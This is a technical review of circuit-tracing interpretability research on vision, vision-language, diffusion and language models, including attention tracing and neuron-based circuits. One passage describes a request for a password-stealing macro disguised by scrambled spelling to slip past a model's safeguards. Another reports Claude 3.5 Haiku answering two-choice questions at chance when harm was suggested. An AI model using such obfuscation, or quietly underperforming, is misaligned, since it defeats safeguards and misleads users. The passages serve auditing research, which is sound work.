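One published circuit explains how ViT recognises a picture of a Granny Smith, a green apple. In layers 0 to 5, the circuit consists mainly of features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, and by layer 8 features for round fruit have replaced them. In layer 9, a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape. It persists to the last layer, where it contributes most to the label.

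The circuit suggests that colour and shape both contribute to this label, but the researchers don't report testing this by suppressing "green" alone. The circuit also doesn't show how the information reaches the token that produces the answer. Many vision transformers have a class token, an extra token that gathers information from the patches, and averaging over tokens hides when this happens. Olson, Hinck and colleagues trained an SAE on the class token at each of the 40 layers of a larger DINOv2 model (*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). In early layers, the class token held almost no information about the label. By layer 36, there were 90 features that each matched a group of ImageNet labels, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. They didn't trace where the class token's information came from.

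The residual replacement model was also used to find misleading cues. Many ImageNet photographs of freight cars show graffiti, and earlier work had found that classifiers treat the graffiti as evidence for the label. In the last layer of ViT's circuit for one such photograph, three features lead to "freight car", one each for containers, wheels and graffiti. The circuit also identifies an internal feature that carries the cue, which the earlier experiments on horse pictures with source tags did not.

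They repeated this for seven labels with known misleading cues. For each label, they drew a circuit for one photograph, picked out the misleading feature and removed it from the model. They then checked whether the model could distinguish pictures of the real object from pictures that contained only the cue. The measure is the probability that the real object gets the higher score, averaged over the labels:

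| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Real object scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| ViT without the misleading features | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| ViT with SpuFix | 84.8% | 91.7% |

Removing one feature per label, found from a single photograph, worked almost as well as SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training pictures for a label. This may be partly because the circuits of pictures with the same label share many features in late layers, so a feature found from one photograph also matters for others.

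Overall accuracy can easily miss side effects, because the seven labels make up less than one percent of ImageNet's labels. The researchers also knew which cue to look for. The result shows that researchers can use a circuit to find the feature for a known cue, but finding an unknown cue would be harder.

### Circuits in a vision-language model

A vision-language model produces text about a picture. Yang and colleagues traced circuits in Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. Its vision encoder divides a picture into 4,096 patches and combines them into 256 image tokens. A 34-layer language model then processes these tokens together with the text. Unlike text tokens, the image tokens can all use information from one another.

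Yang and colleagues trained a TopK transcoder for every MLP in the language model, with 48 active features per token. The training data were text, captioned photographs, and questions about pictures. The circuits begin at the image tokens, so they don't show how the vision encoder produced those tokens from the patches. The features are also harder to interpret, because after encoding, an image token no longer corresponds to a fixed square of the picture. Yang and colleagues used the encoder's attention patterns to estimate which regions each token represents, but these estimates sometimes missed the relevant region.

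Generating a graph took about 20 minutes on one H100 processor, while computing example activations for about 1,000 of its features took 20 hours. Experts then labelled the features, grouped them and drew each circuit by hand. Adding a small set of related pictures often helped, such as 30 other pictures of sea otters for a circuit about a sea otter.

Given a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet", the model answers "Mars". In the circuit, features for a planet's appearance lead to more specific ones, and finally to a feature for both the word "Mars" and the appearance of Mars. Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual Mars features in the middle layers and activated features from the circuit for a picture of Earth. The later features changed to ones for Earth, and the model answered "Earth".

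In the same circuit, features for planets activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a visual association the model has learned. The shuttle features are active, but there is no evidence that they affect the answer "Mars". They could also represent a broader concept, such as space travel or pictures taken in space.

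Gemma was shown a picture of a hand with six fingers and asked how many there were. It answered five. The graph contains a direct path from the image tokens, through features for a hand and the number five, to the answer "5". The model seems to have relied on what hands usually look like instead of counting. The logit for "6" was no higher than the logits for unrelated digits such as 7 and 1.

The cause of the error remains unclear, partly because the paper gives two accounts. Its main text says that features for a hand outweigh features for the digit 6, while its appendix reports that no feature for six, or for six objects, appeared in the graph. If the image tokens contain no information about the sixth finger, the vision encoder caused the error, and the language model couldn't have corrected it. Researchers could check this by training a probe to count fingers from the image tokens.

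The paper is also ambiguous about how the model adds numbers in a picture. For an image showing 1 + 2, Yang and colleagues found features for small numerals, for groups of three objects and for the region around 3 on a chart axis. In the main text they suggest that the model does part of the addition with visual features, but in the appendix they suggest that features for mathematical operations in later layers do it. They acknowledge that they find it hard to distinguish features that compute a result from features that only represent it.

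Yang and colleagues ran all the interventions on the replacement model and judged the changes by looking at the output, without measuring success rates. The Mars experiment shows that the features can control the answer in the replacement model. Researchers would need to repeat it in Gemma, the original model, to find out whether Gemma responds the same way.

### Tracing a feature in an image generator

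A diffusion model generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in several steps. *DifFRACT*, from June 2026, applies circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], which turns a text prompt into a picture in four steps. In the first 19 of the model's 57 layers, text and image have separate residual streams and MLPs, and exchange information only through attention. In the other 38, the same weights process both streams together. *DifFRACT* trains one transcoder per stream in each of the first 16 layers, 32 in total, with 49,152 features each.

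The same network runs at every step, but its activations change as the noise disappears. Each transcoder therefore also receives the current step $t$ and uses it to adjust its input $x$:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot (1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the vectors. Without this adjustment, the text transcoder at layer 6 had about twice the error, and the one at layer 12 needed several times as many active features. The adjustment made little difference for the image stream.

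When all 32 transcoders replaced the MLPs, the model still produced pictures with similar composition and style, but fine details changed. The final image vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals.

A picture has no single logit to trace back from, so each graph explains one feature, such as a "cat" feature at one image position and one step. With attention and normalisation frozen, the edge formula from language models splits the feature's preactivation into contributions from earlier features, errors, the prompt and the noisy image. Because attention covers both the text and image streams, a text feature for "cat" can have a direct edge to an image feature for the animal.

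A graph for an image feature typically has about 10,000 nodes. Adding up the contributions of each feature over all positions reduces this to about 1,000 nodes, and the researchers then prune the graph. In the pruned graphs, features account for 46 percent of an image target's preactivation (minus a constant), error nodes for 30 percent and the model's inputs for 12 percent. Simplifying the graph loses the rest. For targets in the text stream, features account for 84 percent.

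The graphs show that image features depend less on the text stream as generation proceeds. Across 20 image features, the text stream supplied 89.9 percent of the total edge strength at the first step and 5.4 percent at the last. This agrees with earlier findings that the prompt matters most at the start. To test this pattern, the researchers suppressed text features for "cat" while the model generated 36 pictures of cats. The cat disappeared from 72.2 percent of the pictures when they suppressed the features in the first two steps, and from none when they did so in the last two.

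### Changing what the generator draws

The researchers browsed about 2,000 features and drew about 150 graphs to find cases worth testing. They then ran ten sets of interventions on FLUX.1[schnell], and annotators judged the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them. Most interventions were very strong, multiplying activations by factors such as −30 or −80. But strength alone doesn't explain the effects, because in one control, applying a factor of −30 to two features with weak edges to the target left all 85 pictures unchanged.

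One graph contains a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and has negative edges to features for cats. This suggests that the model suppresses cats when someone asks for a dog. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in only one. Inverting that text feature alone never produced a cat. When the researchers combined the two interventions, a cat appeared in 36.1 percent of the pictures. They used different strengths in the combined test, so it doesn't fully isolate the text feature's effect.

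A second case concerns colours that contradict the model's expectations. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX usually draws a red one. The graph for the image feature "red" shows a conflict between text features that associate stop signs with red and features for the word "white". Suppressing the "red" feature alone helped only in some pictures. The researchers therefore also suppressed three text features from its graph, and compared this with other ways of choosing three features. They tested eight prompts with 30 pictures each:

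| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| "Red" and three more active than on a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| "Red" and three often active together with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three from its graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over features that are often active together with "red" is small. The 5.4-point difference in producing the right colour isn't statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed fewer objects, but these figures come from one annotator. When a vision-language model judged the same pictures, the difference in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

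The graph's advantage was larger in two other generators, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium. Among pictures that originally had the wrong colour, features chosen from the graph corrected 81.9 percent in FLUX.1[dev] and 65.7 percent in SD3.5-medium. Features chosen by joint activity corrected 62.7 and 41.4 percent. However, only the vision-language model judged these pictures.

The choice of judge mattered even more in an experiment on baseball bats. The graph for a "baseball bat" feature includes text features for related words such as "glove" and "batter", which aren't active on the word "bat". According to the annotators, suppressing these text features turned the bat into a plain stick in 87.5 percent of pictures. The figure was only 37.5 percent when the vision-language model judged the pictures, because it still classified many of the sticks as bats.

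Other tests show that a feature with a clear label may have little effect on the picture. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", FLUX has text features for emptiness, but amplifying them raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75 to 12.5 percent. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat every time. The model therefore seems to represent the negation in the text stream but makes little use of it when generating the picture. Object counts are also imprecise. For prompts that asked for five objects, the model produced 5.31 on average, and amplifying the features for "five" raised this to 6.44.

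### Findings that carry over from language models

Image models also build abstract concepts from simpler ones. Their early features often respond to a single patch, much as early features in language models often respond to a single word. In both kinds of model, features in the middle layers are the hardest to label. In ViT, features for colour contrast combine into line detectors, which combine into curve detectors. Olah and colleagues had found similar circuits in InceptionV1, so the pattern isn't limited to transformers.

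The image model's "dog" feature suppresses cats, much as "known answer" features suppress refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both models, researchers needed interventions much stronger than normal activity to change the output. The swap from Mars to Earth resembles the swap from Texas to California, but it is weaker evidence because Lindsey and colleagues made the Texas swap in the original model.

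There is less evidence about cross-layer features in image models because none of these studies used a CLT. Yang and colleagues often saw many near-identical visual features active at once and suggest that CLTs might help, although CLTs could also skip steps, as in the hand-built network.

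## What a traced circuit leaves out

An attribution graph can misrepresent what it contains, for example when a feature has a misleading label or a CLT feature skips a step that the model takes. It can also leave things out. Pruning removes nodes with little influence on the output, so it mostly shortens the list of concepts. An omission is more serious if it excludes a particular kind of concept regardless of importance, because the list then gives a biased picture of how the model reached its output.

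### Frozen attention

A graph built with frozen attention patterns can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues found that this makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph, features on the first "Sally" lead directly to "say Sally" features and to the output. This shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not why it copied "Sally" rather than another earlier word. The likely mechanism is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word, here "Aunt", and copies the word that followed it. Researchers had already worked this out in two-layer attention-only models, so Ameisen and colleagues admit that their graph could count as a step backwards.

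The omission matters more when the answer requires knowledge. When a user asks in what year World War II ended and offers the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers B. The graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three features, missing from the graph, that seem to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

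Freezing the attention patterns biases the list of concepts in a traced circuit. If a concept influences the answer only by changing where the model attends, the circuit has no edge for that influence. The usual interventions can't reveal the omission, because they also keep the attention patterns at their original values.

### Tracing attention to pairs of features

To decide how much token $i$ draws on token $j$, a head first computes a score. It multiplies the residual stream at $i$ by one matrix to get a query, and the stream at $j$ by another to get a key. The score is the dot product of the two:

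$$s_{ij} = (W_Q\, x_i) \cdot (W_K\, x_j) = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$$

The head then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for all the tokens it can attend to, which gives the attention weights $A_{ij}$.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write both residual stream vectors as sums of features. If the features on token $i$ have activations $a_m$ and vectors $v_m$, and those on token $j$ have activations $a_n$ and vectors $v_n$, the score becomes

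$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m\, a_n \left(v_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_n\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that contributed most to the score.

In a made-up example, a feature for "needs a multiple-choice answer" is active at strength 2 on the last token, a "correct answer" feature is active at strength 3 on 1945, and the term in brackets is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If the three options would otherwise have equal scores and the head ignores all other tokens, this raises the share of attention on 1945 from 33 to 91 percent. But a pair that added 3 to the scores of all three options would leave their shares unchanged. A large contribution to a score is therefore not always important, and the method doesn't automatically identify pairs that matter because they lower attention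 to other tokens.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads copying the name to the last token attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' keys at "Sally", the model stopped copying and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads.

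An earlier group of heads supplies the information that Sally is an aunt. In these heads, queries from features for first names match keys from features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", so the token "Sally" attends to "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues didn't study the effect of word order, which probably matters when a text mentions several people with titles.

For the question about the war, the relevant attention heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C changed the model's answer, which is good evidence that the model uses this concept to choose. But this doesn't explain how the model knows that 1945 is correct. Features for 1945 as the year the war ended and features for the question's reference to the end of the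 war both seem to contribute, but error nodes hide the details.

### Concepts that act through attention

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question has "red" instead. They expected the model to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. In both cases, they traced the answer back to fairly similar features on the word "banana", but different attention heads carried the information. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and activates a feature for plausible properties. Another group attends to it when the colour doesn't fit, and activates a feature for statements that clash.

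To test this, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and activated a "red" one in the queries of these heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without first computing the sum. In a graph with frozen attention, a reader would see "banana" leading to two opposite answers but could not tell why.

In a preliminary result from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When a sentence before each question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. Harm-detecting features on the key side interact with refusal features on the query side to lower attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent. An auditor would care about the role of harm and refusal here,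 but a graph with frozen attention would show neither this interaction nor its effect on the answer.

### The costs of tracing attention

Explaining a head's attention is only useful if researchers know which edges the head contributes to. This is hard to determine in a graph made from transcoder features, because an edge between distant layers can run through a chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path can go through any one of them or skip attention, so there are 13 possibilities at each layer. Over ten layers, there are $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, possible routes, even without counting the different tokens a path could visit.

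Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, so they can calculate each head's share. But the edges pass through the MLP's neurons again, so they are no longer linear and may describe only how the model responds to small changes on that one prompt. They also tried transcoders for attention layers and SAEs on the output of attention layers, but with both, errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

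A label for a head can also be too narrow. Using *HeadVis*, a tool for studying heads across many texts, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that a head's general behavior rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. For example, the mechanism that selects answers in multiple-choice questions also operates on a much wider range of texts. The pairs of features found on one prompt may correctly explain what the head does there without showing its general function.

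### Making attention easier to trace

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give each head a gate for every pair of tokens, which either lets information through or blocks it completely. They then train an existing model further to keep as few gates open as possible, on the condition that its prediction loss stays near a target. In both models they tested, the final loss was within 0.01 of the target:

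| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections left | 0.22% | 0.44% |

The loss rose slightly, but more than 99 percent of the connections between tokens disappeared. Draye and colleagues then trained one CLT on the original GPT-2 and another on the sparse version, and compared ten pruned graphs. In the sparse model, they needed on average 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 percent of the attention behind an edge. The calculation took minutes per graph instead of hours, because closed gates contribute exactly zero.

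For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 percent of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. The keys of the five heads depended mostly on features for "opposite" and "large". Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found for a similar French prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Claude, though, the "opposite" features acted through the queries, and suppressing them there made the model predict synonyms of "small".

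The main drawback is that the circuit belongs to a different model from the original. The extra training is meant to reorganise attention, so a similar loss doesn't show that the original model used the same concepts in the same way. The results for features also cover only GPT-2, trained further on passages of just 64 tokens, because training a CLT for the larger OLMo would have taken too much compute.

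*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a LessWrong post, also uses GPT-2 as its test case and leaves the original model unchanged. In each layer, one transcoder learns features for the queries and another for the keys, and together they have to reproduce the attention pattern of every head. About 10 to 20 features are active per token, with more in later layers, so each attention score splits into at most a few hundred pairs of query and key features. Other transcoders replace the MLPs and the values, the information that heads copy.

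This makes attention part of the replacement model, but every layer now needs four transcoders instead of one. Errors in attention scores can also have large effects. If a reconstructed score is too high by 0.7, the token gets about twice as much weight relative to the others, because $e^{0.7} \approx 2$. Matching the attention pattern isn't enough to identify the right queries and keys, since rotating both in the same way leaves every score unchanged.

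### Unexplained error

Error nodes show where a graph's explanation stops, but nothing in the graph marks what freezing attention leaves out, which is how the model computed its attention patterns. In most published graphs, the remaining features are enough to reveal a mechanism, but Ameisen and colleagues also describe a case in which they were not.

A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an Office macro that finds passwords and sends them elsewhere, but scrambled the spelling and capital letters to disguise the request. The model refused. Refusal features were active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal any further back. The graph doesn't show whether the model recognised the word "passwords", recognised the purpose of the macro, or reacted to the strange spelling.

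The CLT probably failed because it was trained on ordinary text, which looks very different from this prompt. Researchers could graph the same request with normal spelling, but the model might detect the harm differently when the words are easy to read. This is a particular problem for audits, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual prompts.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error but have not removed it. The missing concepts are probably not a random sample, because a dictionary with too few features is likely to learn common concepts before rare ones, as most of the SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test did. The list is then biased towards common concepts, and on unusual prompts it may lack the ones that matter most.

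Even when an error edge is small, a lot may be missing, because the effects of missing concepts can cancel out. If one missing concept raises a feature's score by 2 and another lowers it by 1.9, the error node contributes only 0.1. Both concepts have a substantial effect, but in the graph the features would appear to explain nearly everything.

### Concepts that matter because they are inactive

Circuit tracing follows the few hundred features active on each token and ignores the millions that are inactive, though an inactive feature can also matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuit for known names, for example, the model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because other features have switched off the "can't answer" feature.

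Suppose that the "can't answer" feature receives 2.5 from features that are active in any chat and −3 from "known answer" features (again, these numbers are made up). Its score is −0.5, so its activation is zero, and so are all the edges leaving it. The default graph therefore leaves out the feature and the edges through which "known answer" features prevent a refusal. A reader may see "Michael Jordan" and "basketball" in the graph but not what led the model to answer instead of refusing.

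This omission also biases the list toward concepts that promote the output, because concepts that would have changed the output are missing. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand, but they need to know which one to add. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared pairs of prompts, such as a question about Michael Jordan and another about the unknown Michael Batkin, and studied features that were active on at least one. The "can't answer" feature was active for Batkin, so they knew to look for what suppressed it for Jordan.

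The choice of the second prompt determines what such a comparison can reveal. If the researchers had compared Jordan with another famous athlete, "can't answer" would probably have been inactive for both, and they would have missed it. This approach also requires researchers to start with a hypothesis, which they don't need when exploring an attribution graph.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search for features that are one ablation away from being active. Researchers would remove each active feature in turn and record which inactive features become active. This would find the "can't answer" feature if a single feature were suppressing it. But if two features each contributed −3, removing either one would leave a score of −0.5, and "can't answer" would stay off. The search would also be slow, because with about 235 active features per token, even a 20-token prompt would need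 around 4,700 ablations.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

A graph drawn for a single prompt limits what researchers can conclude about other prompts, although it doesn't remove any concepts from the list for the prompt it describes. Virtual weights through the residual stream alone could in principle overcome this limit, because the weight $V_{st}$ from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is the same on every prompt.

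*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference as interactions through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A simple estimate shows why there is so much interference. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 0.02 in size, but the largest among 10 million such pairs is about 0.11. A feature with millions of possible partners will therefore have some fairly strong connections by chance, and these can outrank weaker connections that the model uses.

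One remedy is to use data on which features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues first consider the expected residual attribution, which averages the direct effect of $s$ over all tokens and counts it only where $t$ is active:

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\right] V_{st}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 if $t$ is active and 0 otherwise. This treats weak and strong activations of $t$ alike, although weak ones often have unrelated meanings. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), the scaled weight that they used for the feature that promotes names of games. It multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. The following invented example uses a harbour feature as the target:

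| Source | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighthouse | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Car park | −0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The violin feature has the largest positive weight but is never active together with the harbour feature, so TWERA correctly removes it. However, the sky feature now ranks above the lighthouse feature, despite having a weight ten times smaller, because the sky is in almost every picture of a harbour. The car park feature switches the harbour feature off so reliably that the two are never active together, so it also gets a score of zero, the same as a feature with no connection to the harbour feature.

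TWERA therefore can't fully replace contrasting prompts, because both "violin" and "car park" are absent when "harbour" is active. Both kinds of weight also leave out everything that attention carries between tokens. Including it would require predicting where the heads attend on any prompt.

Restricting the features to a narrow subject avoids some of these problems. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku made sense. Features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. Together, the weights describe a general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. The restriction worked because the researchers could list every case, which they can't do for harbours or refusals.

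It is also unclear how much of the apparent interference is real. Anthropic had suggested that virtual weights between features that are never active together were interference weights, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic had no further evidence for this. Some of these weights could instead suppress a feature, as the one from "car park" does. To study this in a simpler setting, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and measured how much each virtual weight affects the model's outputs and whether it helps. Such a measurement could separate the two cases, because removing the weight from "car park" would make the harbour feature active in the wrong pictures, while removing the one from "violin" would change nothing.

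## Circuits built from the model's own neurons

Error nodes, skipped steps and features that change with the random seed all arise because researchers trace a second network's features instead of the model's own parts. If the model's MLP neurons gave circuits that were just as small and readable, researchers could avoid all three problems by doing without transcoders. Several groups argued in 2026 that neurons are good enough for tracing circuits, at least in modern language models.

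Neurons have one advantage over SAE features. In a plain MLP, a neuron reads and writes along fixed vectors, as a transcoder feature does, so the direct contribution of one neuron to a later one has the same simple form, $a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$. The neurons' contributions also add up to the MLP's whole output, apart from a constant, so a graph that includes every neuron needs no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues mention that attribution graphs built from neurons could still be useful, but they thought CLT graphs were enough of an improvement to justify training the CLTs.

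### Activations and output coordinates

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they treated the coordinates of the MLP's output vector as the neurons, rather than the activations that produce this vector. Like the axes of the residual stream, these coordinates have no special status. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

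### The linearised backward pass

To find a circuit, researchers need to know how much each neuron matters. Arora and colleagues first estimated this with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between a baseline activation and the real one. This took ten backward passes and can be noisy in deep networks. They then switched to RelP, which takes only one backward pass.

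RelP runs the model forwards as usual. On the way back, it treats the attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants, as in an attribution graph. It also has to deal with the neurons themselves, which in Llama are more complicated than a ReLU. Each one multiplies two scores:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

The vectors $g$ and $u$ are fixed input weights, and $\sigma(z)$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first factor acts as a gate, since a strongly negative $g \cdot x$ brings it close to zero. When the gate is open, the sign of $u \cdot x$ determines whether the activation is positive or negative.

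RelP treats $\sigma(g \cdot x)$ as a constant and halves the gradient through each of the other two factors, $g \cdot x$ and $u \cdot x$. If $g \cdot x = 2$ and $u \cdot x = 3$, then $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88 and the activation is about 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Each factor gets half of this as credit, 2.64, so the credits add up to the activation. Without the halving, they would add up to twice the activation, and the excess would grow with every layer.

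The attribution score of a neuron $v$ is

$$\text{score}(v) = \left(v(x) - v(x')\right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $m$ is the quantity to explain, such as the difference between two logits, and $x'$ is a contrasting input. If there is no contrasting input, researchers replace $v(x')$ with zero. They rank the neurons by score and keep the top ones. The scores are approximations, so removing the transcoder doesn't remove every source of error, but Arora and colleagues test the resulting circuits in the original model.

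### Neurons that control subject–verb agreement

The main test used incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". It covered four types of sentence, each with 300 pairs for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. In each pair, the subject is singular in one sentence and plural in the other. The quantity $m$ is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

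Arora and colleagues scored each circuit on faithfulness and completeness. To measure faithfulness, they set all neurons outside the circuit to their average activations and measured how much of $m$ remained. The ideal score is 1. To measure completeness, they set the circuit's own neurons to their averages instead, and the ideal score is 0. For attribution graphs, by contrast, a higher completeness score is better.

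With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. The paper's abstract gives the circuit size as roughly 100, a figure best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

For comparison, the researchers built circuits from publicly available SAEs with eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than circuits from SAEs on the MLP outputs. RelP closed this gap. The SAE circuits could even include error terms as nodes, which helps their scores. Neurons also did well when the researchers found circuits without contrasting sentences, which matters for behaviours that have no obvious opposite.

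The connections were less compact. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which can form up to about 500,000 pairs, and removed the weakest edges between them. They had to keep about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of over 80 percent. Pruned attribution graphs often have tens of thousands of edges too, so neither method produces a circuit that a person can read without further grouping.

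The experiment shows that a small set of neurons can control one grammatical choice. It doesn't show that people can interpret these neurons more easily than features, and the comparison didn't include transcoders or CLTs.

### From Dallas to Texas

Arora and colleagues next asked whether neurons could reveal intermediate concepts. They gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced back from the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand.

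For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in an earlier project, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | the word "capital", Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | the word "state", statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
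| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | contexts that involve capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

The groups match the ones that Lindsey and colleagues found with a CLT in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different model. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" neurons, Llama still named a state capital, but for another state. Changing any of the other groups except "State" also changed the most likely answer. However, they chose a separate strength for each group, from −4 to 4 times its normal activation. They also knew which steps to look for when they selected the neurons, and they selected fewer than a tenth of them. The "Dallas" neurons aren't specific to Dallas, so the label describes their role on this prompt.

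One neuron, active on "is" in sentences about state capitals, gives more general evidence. Rescaling it changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. For the Dallas question, the state is "Texas", which the prompt doesn't mention. The model must therefore have had the state's name available before it produced the capital.

These circuits still have too many neurons to read one by one, so the same group developed ADAG to cluster and describe them automatically.

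### A second look at InceptionV1

The argument that neurons aren't natural units for people to understand began with vision models. One of the examples Anthropic (2023) used to make it was the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this neuron. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, had helped to discover it as a co-author of *Zoom In*. He calls the essay informal and its claim a working hypothesis.

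In his view, the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped contours. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The explanation covers cases beyond the cats and cars that prompted it, but it less obviously accounts for the response to furry cat legs that Olah and colleagues also found.

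Even if the new label is right, the neuron still responds to both cats and cars, according to a 30 October revision to the essay reported in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. The V shape may explain why cats and cars share a neuron. But someone who sees the neuron in a circuit for "cat" still needs other evidence to know whether a cat or a car activated it.

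Cammarata also reinterprets the car signal that spreads to dog neurons in the next layer. If the network stored the signal there to save neurons, a later neuron should recover it from the dog neurons' combined activity. Cammarata reports that none does, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining the network. In the original, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he made architectural improvements that have since become common, without changing the size of the network or the training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. For example, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for each kind. This contradicts the idea that networks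 mix unrelated concepts whenever neurons are scarce, which predicts that the smallest versions would mix them the most.

This is an argument against superposition as the cause of the mess in InceptionV1, but it doesn't make the original network readable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons can represent two concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have its own neuron.

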